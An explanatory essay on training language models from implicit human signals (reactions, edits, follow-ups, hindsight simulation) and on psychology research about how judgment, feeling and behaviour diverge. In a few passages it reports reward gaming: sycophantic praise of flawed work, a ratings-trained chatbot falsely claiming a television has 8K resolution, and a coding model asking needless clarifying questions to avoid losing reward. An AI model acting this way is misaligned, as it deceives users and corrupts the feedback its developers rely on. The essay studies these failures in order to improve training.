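Before RLHF made pairwise labels the standard, a few researchers tried training AI systems on measures that were easier to collect. In *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues showed people drawings by Sketch-RNN, a neural network that produces simple sketches, and recorded their facial expressions through a webcam. They then trained a second network to steer Sketch-RNN towards drawings that it predicted would get more positive expressions. In independent evaluations, people rated the new drawings more highly and showed more positive expressions.

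Yuchen Cui and colleagues (2020) developed the EMPATHIC framework, which uses people's facial reactions to teach an AI a task. Participants watched a computer-controlled taxi do well and badly in a simple game while a camera recorded their reactions. A neural network learned to infer from each reaction how good or bad the event that caused it was. The researchers could then use live reactions to improve the taxi's driving. The same network could also help evaluate a robot arm's movements, although it had not been trained on them.

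For *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor recorded people's pulses instead of their faces, measuring blood flow in their fingers as they drove in a simulator. When a driver is alarmed, the size of each pulse changes. They trained a network to predict this response from the view of the road, then added its predictions to the reward of a car learning to drive itself. The car learned faster and crashed less often while learning.

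These systems showed that a model can learn something useful from unspoken reactions. They also had an advantage that chatbots usually lack, because people could immediately see what they were reacting to. A reader advised to spend a week in bed can't see that it will slow their recovery the way a passenger can see a crash coming. Reading feelings from faces and pulses is also uncertain, and later systems have mostly relied on reactions that users choose to send, such as hearts.

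### Help that feels bad

An obvious objection to training on felt reactions is that useful help is often unpleasant. A student who is told that their proof has a mistake will feel worse than one who is told that it is elegant. A model rewarded for how the student feels would learn to praise the flawed proof, which is sycophancy.

Defenders of experienced utility can reply that the objection leaves out later feelings. The short exercise session caused the person with the sore back 9 points of displeasure. If it spares them half an hour of pain the next day, at one point a minute, it prevents 30 points of displeasure, for a net gain of 21. Kahneman and colleagues argue for counting later moments as fully as earlier ones, partly because discounting the future favours actions that feel good now and do harm later.

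This is a good defence of experienced utility, but it weakens the case for recording reactions to the answer itself. Someone's expression while they read shows only how they feel in the first few minutes, and the answer may affect them for months. To apply the theory properly, a developer would have to keep measuring how the person felt long after the conversation ended, and work out how much of any change was due to the chatbot. This is hardly a problem for jokes, because most of a joke's effect is over by the time the person stops laughing.

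Even a perfect record of someone's feelings over a lifetime would leave out some of what they care about. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had. Similarly, someone may want to know whether their business plan is any good even if they would be happier not knowing. People may also be better off without some of their feelings. Despite their doubts about introspection, Wilson and colleagues think people would benefit from examining the reasons behind feelings such as speech anxiety and racial prejudice.

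Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment" has already established that experience is a relevant standard for the outcome. A developer could easily make that judgment about a bedtime story. For a medical answer, someone would first have to decide how much the patient's feelings should matter relative to the accuracy of the answer, and they couldn't work that out from data on the patient's feelings.

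## The case for training on later behaviour and outcomes

Whether answer A or answer B is better for the person with the sore back depends mostly on what happens to their back. A rater comparing the answers has to predict that outcome, and a reader's feelings are weak evidence of it. The person's behaviour over the following weeks is better evidence. If they follow the exercises, recover and return with a question about their knee, the developer learns something about the answer that nobody could have learned by watching them read it.

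Actions also take effort. Anyone can call a twelve-week exercise plan excellent, but few people would follow it to the end if they thought it was useless. And the actions come from users, not raters.

Developers also have far more behaviour than labels to learn from, because the number of labels depends on how many raters they can pay, while records of use accumulate for as long as people use the system. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages repeated a request with added feedback, such as a correction or clarification, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

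### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Economists call the underlying idea revealed preference. Paul Samuelson developed it in the 1930s and 1940s to study consumers without making claims about what goes on in their minds. If someone can afford either apples or pears and buys the pears, the economist infers that they prefer pears.

Computer scientists have a similar technique called inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse version looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. If drivers slow down outside schools even when the road is clear, the algorithm might infer a penalty for speed near schools. A self-driving car could then apply that penalty on unfamiliar roads.

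This inference requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. A common assumption is that they are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference in value is larger. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the values of the options in place of the scores. Developers who train reward models on labels are therefore already inferring a reward from one kind of behaviour, picking a label. The proposal here applies the same reasoning to things people do for their own purposes.

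### How actions become training data

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft an email and rewrites the opening before sending it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to learn from the change. A developer can train the model to write the edited version, treat the edited version as preferred to the draft, or reward the model for drafts that users change less.

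All three assume that the model could have written the better version, which isn't always true. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied software that drafts clinical notes from recordings of appointments. They estimated from 30,000 appointments that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the appointment. The edit improves the note, but a model trained to imitate it may learn to invent test results.

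Jeong and colleagues couldn't use real edits for a public experiment, so they had a language model simulate edits to hospital discharge summaries. Training on all the edits made the model's drafts more like clinicians' own but added unsupported content. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits and those that reflected one clinician's personal style before training, the drafts kept much of the improvement and avoided most of the unsupported content. Developers therefore have to work out why a user made an edit, just as they have to work out why someone chose a label.

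Copied text has a different problem, because people don't copy everything they like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users copy a reply only if they are both satisfied with it and inclined to copy. Suppose users are satisfied with 60% of factual answers and 60% of casual replies, but copy half of the factual answers that satisfy them and only one in twenty of the casual replies that do. They would then copy 30% of all factual answers and 3% of all casual replies. A reward model that counted every uncopied reply as a failure would rate factual answers far above casual replies, although users like both equally.

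To solve this, the researchers estimate satisfaction and the tendency to copy separately for each reply. But a 3% copying rate could also mean that users like 5% of the replies and copy 60% of those. Their proof that the method is unbiased applies only if it estimates both correctly. They tested it on existing preference datasets with simulated copying, so the results don't show how well it would work with real users.

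Developers can learn more from follow-up messages. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system in which an AI judge reads the messages that software engineers send to a coding assistant. The judge records approval if an engineer accepts the result and moves straight on to a new requirement, and rejection if the engineer rephrases the same requirement.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, manage without a judge or a reward model. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. The researchers then:

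1. calculate how probable the model found each word of its reply when it wrote it
2. add the complaint to the prompt and calculate how probable the model finds the same words now
3. score each word by ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it)
4. train the model to make words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely

Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of continuing with "water" from 0.6 to 0.06. The scores are 0.59 and −2.30, so the model learns to keep answering "YES" but stop there. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct part.

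The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat. One, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. These gains are modest, and a smaller model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions, but the researchers didn't have to collect any new labels.

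The method also favours the user's view. If a user objects to a correct answer because it is unwelcome, and the model would change its answer after reading the objection, training will make it give the changed answer from the start.

Researchers disagree about how useful follow-up messages are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of the feedback helped models with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute weak results to the AI judges that researchers use to measure improvement. They had two models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. With feedback, the larger model fixed 89% of problems, up from 70%, and the smaller model fixed 53%, up from 26%. When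 only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

This is a plausible explanation of the earlier disappointing results, since a judge that can't find a mistake won't reward a model for correcting it. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used an AI judge to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, it agreed only weakly with a human check, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

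The researchers involved all accept that the data are noisy. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the follow-ups, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Its score on their user-based evaluation rose by 23.4 points when they first filtered the data with reward models, but by only 2.5 points when they didn't. Most of the benefit therefore depended on reward models, which developers normally train on verbal judgments.

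Follow-ups are also still mostly verbal judgments, even if unprompted, and users often send them before an answer has had any consequences. The same timing problem applies to signals recorded while someone is reading, such as the mouse movements and gaze in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026).

Programming offers signals that arrive a little later. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In one test, the training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' projects and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. Users who keep an edit have had a chance to run it, so their decision to keep it is closer to an outcome than a first impression is. But the model also learned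 to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to change the reward to stop this.

### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

Most outcomes take longer than that, and it would be unethical to let people come to harm just to collect their ratings afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcomes instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

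They start from a weakness in ordinary RLHF. When someone rates advice at the end of a conversation, the rating depends on how well they expect things to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. It can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making bad advice sound better. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish two values:

- **Foresight value** is how much benefit the person expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
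- **Hindsight value** is how much benefit a separate model of the world predicts, given what the person is likely to do after the conversation.

In simplified notation, where s is the state of the world and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation:

Foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the person's beliefs

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model

Here U is the benefit the person can expect, and E is an average over the possible states. The person's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what they do next, but in the second it no longer affects what the world is like when they do it.

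In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the chatbot has no information about its resolution. The chatbot, which was trained on immediate ratings, said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

Suppose the false claim raised the customer's confidence that B was suitable to 95%, while the real chance stayed at 20%. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

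Simulated outcomes remove the incentive to raise false hopes because the simulator estimates what the television is like without using the chatbot's claims. The estimate may be wrong, but the error doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

To measure whether customers really benefited, Liang and colleagues defined "true utility" as:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
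- −1 if the purchase lacks the feature they need
- the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price they paid, if the purchase has the feature

Buying C therefore scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose what to buy and simulated the result. It also picked the conversation with the more satisfactory service from each pair, either straight after the conversations (for standard training) or after seeing the simulated results (for hindsight training). The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice.

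In the simulated shops, one model trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the researchers simulated outcomes less accurately, using the small chatbot model itself. This fits their argument that a simulator can be useful without being very accurate.

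They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, with half using each chatbot. Each person had one shopping task, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave a measure of regret.

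| Average result | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to suspect that one chatbot was misleading customers. The difference became obvious only when people found out what they had bought.

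This is strong evidence for collecting ratings after the outcome, but not for replacing judgment with behaviour. The training signal was still a verbal rating, and people's decisions to return products were used only to evaluate the chatbots. The comparison therefore shows that people make better judgments when they have more information.

A simulated judge also supplied all the training labels, including those for standard training. Liang and colleagues checked it against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The judge agreed with the majority every time about which shop was better, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and judging whether a television meets a stated requirement is much easier than predicting whether a particular person's back will improve.

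Hindsight also can't correct for what people never find out. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer later learned that their dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that they could have paid less. Real outcomes have the same limitation, since someone whose back recovers in twelve weeks won't know whether different exercises would have worked in six.

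If the only problem is that outcomes arrive late, waiting longer helps. Suppose each step after the conversation matters a fraction γ as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1. After N steps of hindsight, the rewards the rater hasn't yet seen can change a comparison by at most 2γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is 18 with no hindsight, 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50.

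### What people want and how they err

Suppose a developer has no ratings but has a complete record of what people do. The person with the sore back reads the exercise plan and spends the week in bed. They may want to rest, or they may want to exercise and lack the willpower.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They model a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the reward and planner produce together.

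Here are three explanations of the week in bed:

| Reward for exercise | Reward for rest | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Choose the highest reward | Rest |
| 1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward | Rest |
| 0 | 0 | Always rest | Rest |

Suppose three people all rest. The first wants to rest. The second wants to exercise but always does the opposite of what they want. The third wants nothing in particular. All three explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, but they have different implications for what a helpful chatbot should do.

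More observations wouldn't help. If we learn that the person exercises on Tuesdays, we can change each explanation to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. Whatever an AI system does for the person, it can't rule out a reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

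When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, and the three explanations in the table are about as short as possible. A realistic one, in which the person wants to recover but hates discomfort and puts things off, needs a longer program because it has to include those weaknesses. And if we reverse both the reward and the planner in the realistic explanation, we get one that is almost as simple but in which the person wants the opposite.

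The simplicity argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that it won't be the shortest in any reasonable language.

A more obvious objection is that nobody would seriously believe the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but they point out that we reject it because of what we already assume about people, such as that they usually want to avoid pain or regret their mistakes. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. An AI system can't discover these assumptions by observing behaviour, so a developer has to supply them.

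This doesn't automatically favour verbal judgments. Choosing a label is behaviour too, and a rater who always picked the answer they thought was worse could produce perfectly consistent data. Developers who take labels at face value are making the normative assumption that raters pick the answer they think is better. This is easier to accept than assuming that everyone who stays in bed is doing what they want.

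### Two selves and one stream of clicks

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how much a developer can learn by making a more specific assumption. They describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who treats behaviour as preference will refill the bowl, although the guest may hope someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

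Their model applies this to online platforms that sincerely want to benefit their users but can see only how much content they view. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user views one item at a time, and the model has four quantities:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user automatically views the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
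- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.

If the impulsive self doesn't take over, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all. For users who do visit, the average number of items viewed, T, and the average benefit to the reflective self, S, are:

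T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user's reflective self is interested, and the second covers the extra items the user views after they would have preferred to stop.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user views 5 items on average and gets a benefit of 5. The platform then changes its content, and the average rises to 9 items. The new content may stay interesting for longer, with q = 8/9, in which case the benefit rises to 9. Or it may be more moreish, with p = 0.8, in which case the benefit falls to 1. The platform sees 9 items either way. If p keeps rising, the platform sees longer and longer sessions until p passes 5/6, when the benefit becomes negative and the reflective self stops visiting.

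More viewing can be a bad sign even when nobody feels hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that explained the back exercises one message at a time would lengthen the conversation in the same way.

They also prove when viewing time is a fairly safe guide. If no content has a moreishness above α, and the value of all content is within β of some typical value v₀, then choosing the content that people view most costs them at most

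2βT* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T* is how much they would view of the content that is best for them. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 2 and T* = 5, the loss is at most about 1.1. With α = 0.5, it could be as high as 3.1. A developer can't check these conditions from viewing time alone, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest three other sources of evidence about what the reflective self wants.

The simplest method is to ask users. If they say they wanted to view 5 items but they viewed 9, then p/(1 − p) is 4, the number of extra items, so p is 0.8. The platform can also ask how satisfied people were with sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

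A platform can also look at how often users visit. In the model, only the reflective self decides whether to visit, so longer sessions with fewer visits suggest that the impulsive self is doing most of the viewing. A return visit is therefore better evidence than a long session, although return visits can still be a poor target for training.

The third option is to change the design. If the platform suggests a break, users who are still interested will carry on, while those continuing on impulse get a chance to leave. If many users leave at the break, the content was probably moreish.

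All three rely on assumptions that could be wrong. People may open an app out of habit rather than because the reflective self decided to, and they may misreport how long they wanted to stay. The model also leaves out changes in users' habits over time, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not test it on data from a real platform.

They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That seems right for the guest with the crisps, but less obvious for someone who thinks they should be reading about pensions and is happier watching football. The most direct way to find out what the reflective self wants is a survey, which collects considered judgments. Platforms can collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out which kinds of behaviour to trust.

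## How far judgment, feeling and behaviour diverge in psychological experiments

Since the 1930s, psychologists have measured how far judgment, feeling and behaviour agree. They usually report the agreement as a correlation, and most results fall between about 0.1 and 0.6.

Such correlations are a weak basis for predicting what one person will do. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) calculates how often these predictions would be right. Suppose a user is in the top third for how highly they rate a chatbot's advice, and we guess that they are also in the top third for following it. We would be right 33% of the time if ratings and actions were unrelated, and 44% of the time if their correlation were 0.25.

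| Correlation | Someone in the top half on one measure is in the top half on the other | Someone in the top third on one measure is in the top third on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.15 | 55% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 80% |

The figures for the top half come from the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which holds when both measures follow a bell curve. The same formula gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who thinks more highly of the advice also follows it more. A developer would rather know whether the better-rated of two answers is also the one people act on more. Most of the correlations below compare people rather than answers, so they are only a rough guide to that.

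### Judgment and behaviour

Between 1930 and 1932, when hostility to Chinese people was common and open in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask each place whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. He also wrote to places the couple had never visited. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, 128 of these unvisited places replied and 113 said no, so the visits had probably not put the owners off.

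The slides list several flaws in LaPiere's study. A waiter or desk clerk may have served the couple while the owner answered the letter. LaPiere was usually present, although staff served the couple 31 times without him. In the letter he asked about a whole ethnic group, whereas the staff met two well-dressed people who smiled a lot and spoke unaccented English. He also asked what the establishment would do, so the replies measured an intention, not an evaluation.

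We also can't tell whether owners with milder views were more welcoming, because almost every place said no by letter and almost every place served the couple. Saying no by letter is easy, while turning away a polite couple at the front desk may cause a scene. If some responses are harder than others, as Campbell held, the same prejudice could lead an owner to refuse the couple by letter and still serve them in person.

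Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists have commonly misread LaPiere's study as showing a conflict between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act, and he worried that questionnaires failed to measure it. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes his complaint that what researchers call social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation". A rater's choice between two answers about someone else's back also fits that description.

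In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies and found that the correlation between attitudes and behaviour averaged about 0.15 and rarely exceeded 0.30. With a correlation of 0.15, using someone's attitude to predict whether they are in the upper or lower half of a group on some behaviour is only slightly better than tossing a coin. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) treats this review as the point at which social psychologists stopped merely recording the relationship and began to study when attitudes predict behaviour.

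Later reviews found a stronger relationship between attitudes and behaviour. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, found an average correlation of 0.38 across 88 studies. At that correlation, guessing that someone in the top half on attitude is also in the top half on behaviour would be right 62% of the time. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) analysed 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 for behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation was weaker when the behaviour was more difficult or the social pressure was greater.

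*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brings together meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes first and behaviour later. The average correlation between the two was 0.30 across 426 studies. Some of this correlation may reflect habit, since people tend to approve of what they already do. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the figure fell to 0.14. Conner and Norman think 0.14 may be too low, because researchers usually measure past and future behaviour in the same way, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

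People's intentions predict their behaviour better, with an average correlation of 0.42, but a correlation can't show that changing someone's intentions will change their behaviour. To test this, Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. This put the average treated person above about 75% of the untreated group in intention, but above only about 64% in behaviour.

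Even this may overstate how much the intentions changed behaviour. Conner and Norman report that 15 further experiments barely changed intentions (by 0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Treatments can change behaviour in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they can do something. So if a chatbot convinces someone to do their back exercises, they become more likely to do them, but by less than their new enthusiasm suggests.

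### Matching the question to the action

One explanation for the low correlations is that researchers asked about one thing and measured behaviour that concerned another. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, pointed out that any behaviour has a target, an action, a context and a time, and that an attitude can be about the same four things or about something broader. Under their compatibility principle, attitudes predict behaviour well only when the two match closely on these elements. In the research they reviewed, strong relationships appeared only when at least the target and the action matched.

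A 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard shows how much this can matter. They asked married women about birth control in increasingly specific terms, then recorded whether the women used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. The correlations with pill use were:

- 0.08 for attitudes towards birth control
- 0.32 for attitudes towards oral contraceptives
- 0.53 for attitudes towards using oral contraceptives
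- 0.57 for attitudes towards using them during the next two years

Changing the question improved the top-half guess from 53% to 69%. Most of the improvement came from specifying the target and the action, and adding the time helped little. Armitage and Christian also report that Kraus pooled eight studies that deliberately varied how specific the questions were, and again specific attitudes predicted specific behaviour better than general attitudes did.

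A pairwise label on the two answers about back pain matches poorly with what the user later does:

| Element | What the rater's label is about | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Answer A compared with answer B | The exercises in answer A |
| Action | Being the better answer under the guidelines | Doing the exercises |
| Context | Paid work on a stranger's prompt | Home, with a sore back |
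| Time | The moment of reading | The next twelve weeks |

The principle therefore predicts a weak relationship between labels and what people do, even if nobody's judgment conflicts with their behaviour. A developer who wanted a closer match could ask the user, "How good an idea would it be for you to do these exercises at home over the next twelve weeks?" An attitude can also be too broad to predict a specific action. A user's general opinion of a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they will open it tomorrow, but it should be a better guide to how much they use it over a year, because a year's use covers a broad range of behaviour.

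However, as a question becomes more specific to an action, answering it becomes more like predicting one's own behaviour, and a developer learns less about anything else from the answer. The user's opinion of the twelve-week plan may predict whether they do the exercises without showing whether the plan is medically sound.

### Feeling and behaviour

Many studies, like the low-fat diet study, have used separate scales for benefit and enjoyment. In the research that Conner and Norman review, enjoyment scores correlate with behaviour at 0.30 and benefit scores at 0.19. When researchers analyse both together and control for past behaviour, only enjoyment still predicts what people do.

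Experiments on physical activity found something similar. Programmes to encourage exercise improved people's feelings about it by 0.43 standard deviations. In the 14 studies that also measured activity, activity rose by 0.38 standard deviations, and it rose most where feelings had improved most. So if the person with the sore back says the exercises would help but would be miserable to do, we should probably expect them to give up.

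Much of this evidence comes from health behaviour, which may exaggerate how much better feelings predict behaviour than judgments do. Nearly everyone agrees that exercise is good for them, so a question about its benefits can't separate those who will do it from those who won't. The enjoyment scales are also verbal ratings of how an activity usually feels or would feel, not records of reactions as they happen. Their success therefore doesn't show that a smile or a racing pulse would predict behaviour equally well.

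Feelings also seem to predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. In 1986 Murray Millar and Abraham Tesser had people try puzzles while thinking about either how the puzzles made them feel or why they liked or disliked them. Some participants could then play with the puzzles, while others expected a test of analytical ability and could use them to practise. The attitudes of people who had thought about their feelings better predicted play, while those of people who had thought about their reasons better predicted practice.

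*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) collected experiments in which people formed an attitude to something new. In one, by Timothy Wilson and Dana Dunn, the correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.25 among people who had analysed their reasons, 0.53 among those who had concentrated on their feelings and 0.54 among those who had done neither. Analysing reasons seems to have done harm, as in the jam and poster studies, while concentrating on feelings brought no gain. But each group had fewer than 50 people, and in a later experiment with 21 people per group, the correlation was 0.60 whether or not people gave reasons.

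People use chatbots both for enjoyment and for practical tasks. If the puzzle results carry over, how much a parent enjoys a chatbot's bedtime story should be a good guide to whether they ask for another, while someone filling in a tax return should be more likely to act on their judgment of the advice than on how pleasant it was to read.

### Feeling and judgment

According to Conner and Norman, ratings of enjoyment and benefit are only moderately correlated. Both ratings are questionnaire answers, so the correlation is between two verbal reports. Comparing judgment with feeling more directly requires a measure of feeling other than a questionnaire, and the available measures don't agree very well with each other.

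In *The Tie That Binds?* (2005), Iris Mauss and colleagues recorded people's feelings, facial expressions and bodily responses, second by second, during a film with amusing and sad scenes. Reported feelings and facial expressions rose and fell together closely, but bodily responses, such as changes in heart rate and sweating, were only modestly related to either. Facial expressions and bodily responses were more closely related when people were more intensely amused, but not when they were more intensely sad.

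Later work suggests that facial expressions match feelings less closely than Mauss and colleagues found. In a 2021 meta-analysis of six emotions, including happiness, fear and disgust, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of the emotion people reported and the intensity of the facial expression that is supposed to go with it. One possible reason for the difference is that Mauss and colleagues followed each person over time, so their result wasn't affected by some people being generally more expressive than others.

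The size of the gap a study finds between raters' judgments and their feelings may depend on how it measures feeling. When someone's self-report doesn't match their heart rate, it isn't obvious which is misleading. They may say they feel fine to be polite, or their heart may be racing because they have just climbed the stairs.

Even people's reports of their own feelings can differ during and after an experience. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having a treatment that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Among the colonoscopy patients, the later judgment had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from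 four minutes to over an hour.

This is the same peak-end pattern as in the cold-water experiment, and a randomised trial in 2003 showed that it could affect patients' later behaviour. Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman added a short period to the end of a colonoscopy for half of 682 patients. The doctor left the tip of the instrument in place, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had gone before. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9, and were slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy over the following years. A clinic that took the extra return visits as a sign of a gentler procedure would have been mistaken, because these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant but had been through more discomfort in total.

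People also mispredict their own feelings. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied students whose university assigned them to halls of residence at random. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable hall than in an undesirable one. A year later, those in desirable and undesirable halls were about equally happy. The researchers attribute the error to students thinking about what differed between the halls, such as location and rooms, and neglecting what the halls had in common.

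Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that many findings that people overestimate their future feelings come partly from mismatched questions. Researchers ask people how an event will make them feel, then later ask how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking about the event. In studies of an election and an exam, people accurately predicted their feelings about the event itself. They overestimated only when the later question didn't mention the event. This is much like the compatibility problem, applied to feelings. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies with matching questions, so the size of the error is still in dispute.

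A user who picks the more encouraging of two answers because it will "keep me going" is predicting how it will affect them later. The encouragement may feel as good as they expected whenever they think about it, but still make little difference to an ordinary day.

### How much of the gap is measurement error?

Careless answers, ambiguous questions and passing distractions all lower a correlation, even when the underlying attitude and behaviour match perfectly. Psychologists estimate the damage from a measure's reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two rounds of the same measurement. A formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 then estimates what the correlation would have been without random error:

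corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Kraus's average correlation between attitude and behaviour is 0.38. If the attitude questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a single observation of behaviour has a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect match between attitude and behaviour would produce an observed correlation of only 0.63, the square root of 0.8 × 0.5. Dividing 0.38 by 0.63 gives a corrected correlation of 0.60, which raises the share of variation that attitude and behaviour have in common from 14% to 36%.

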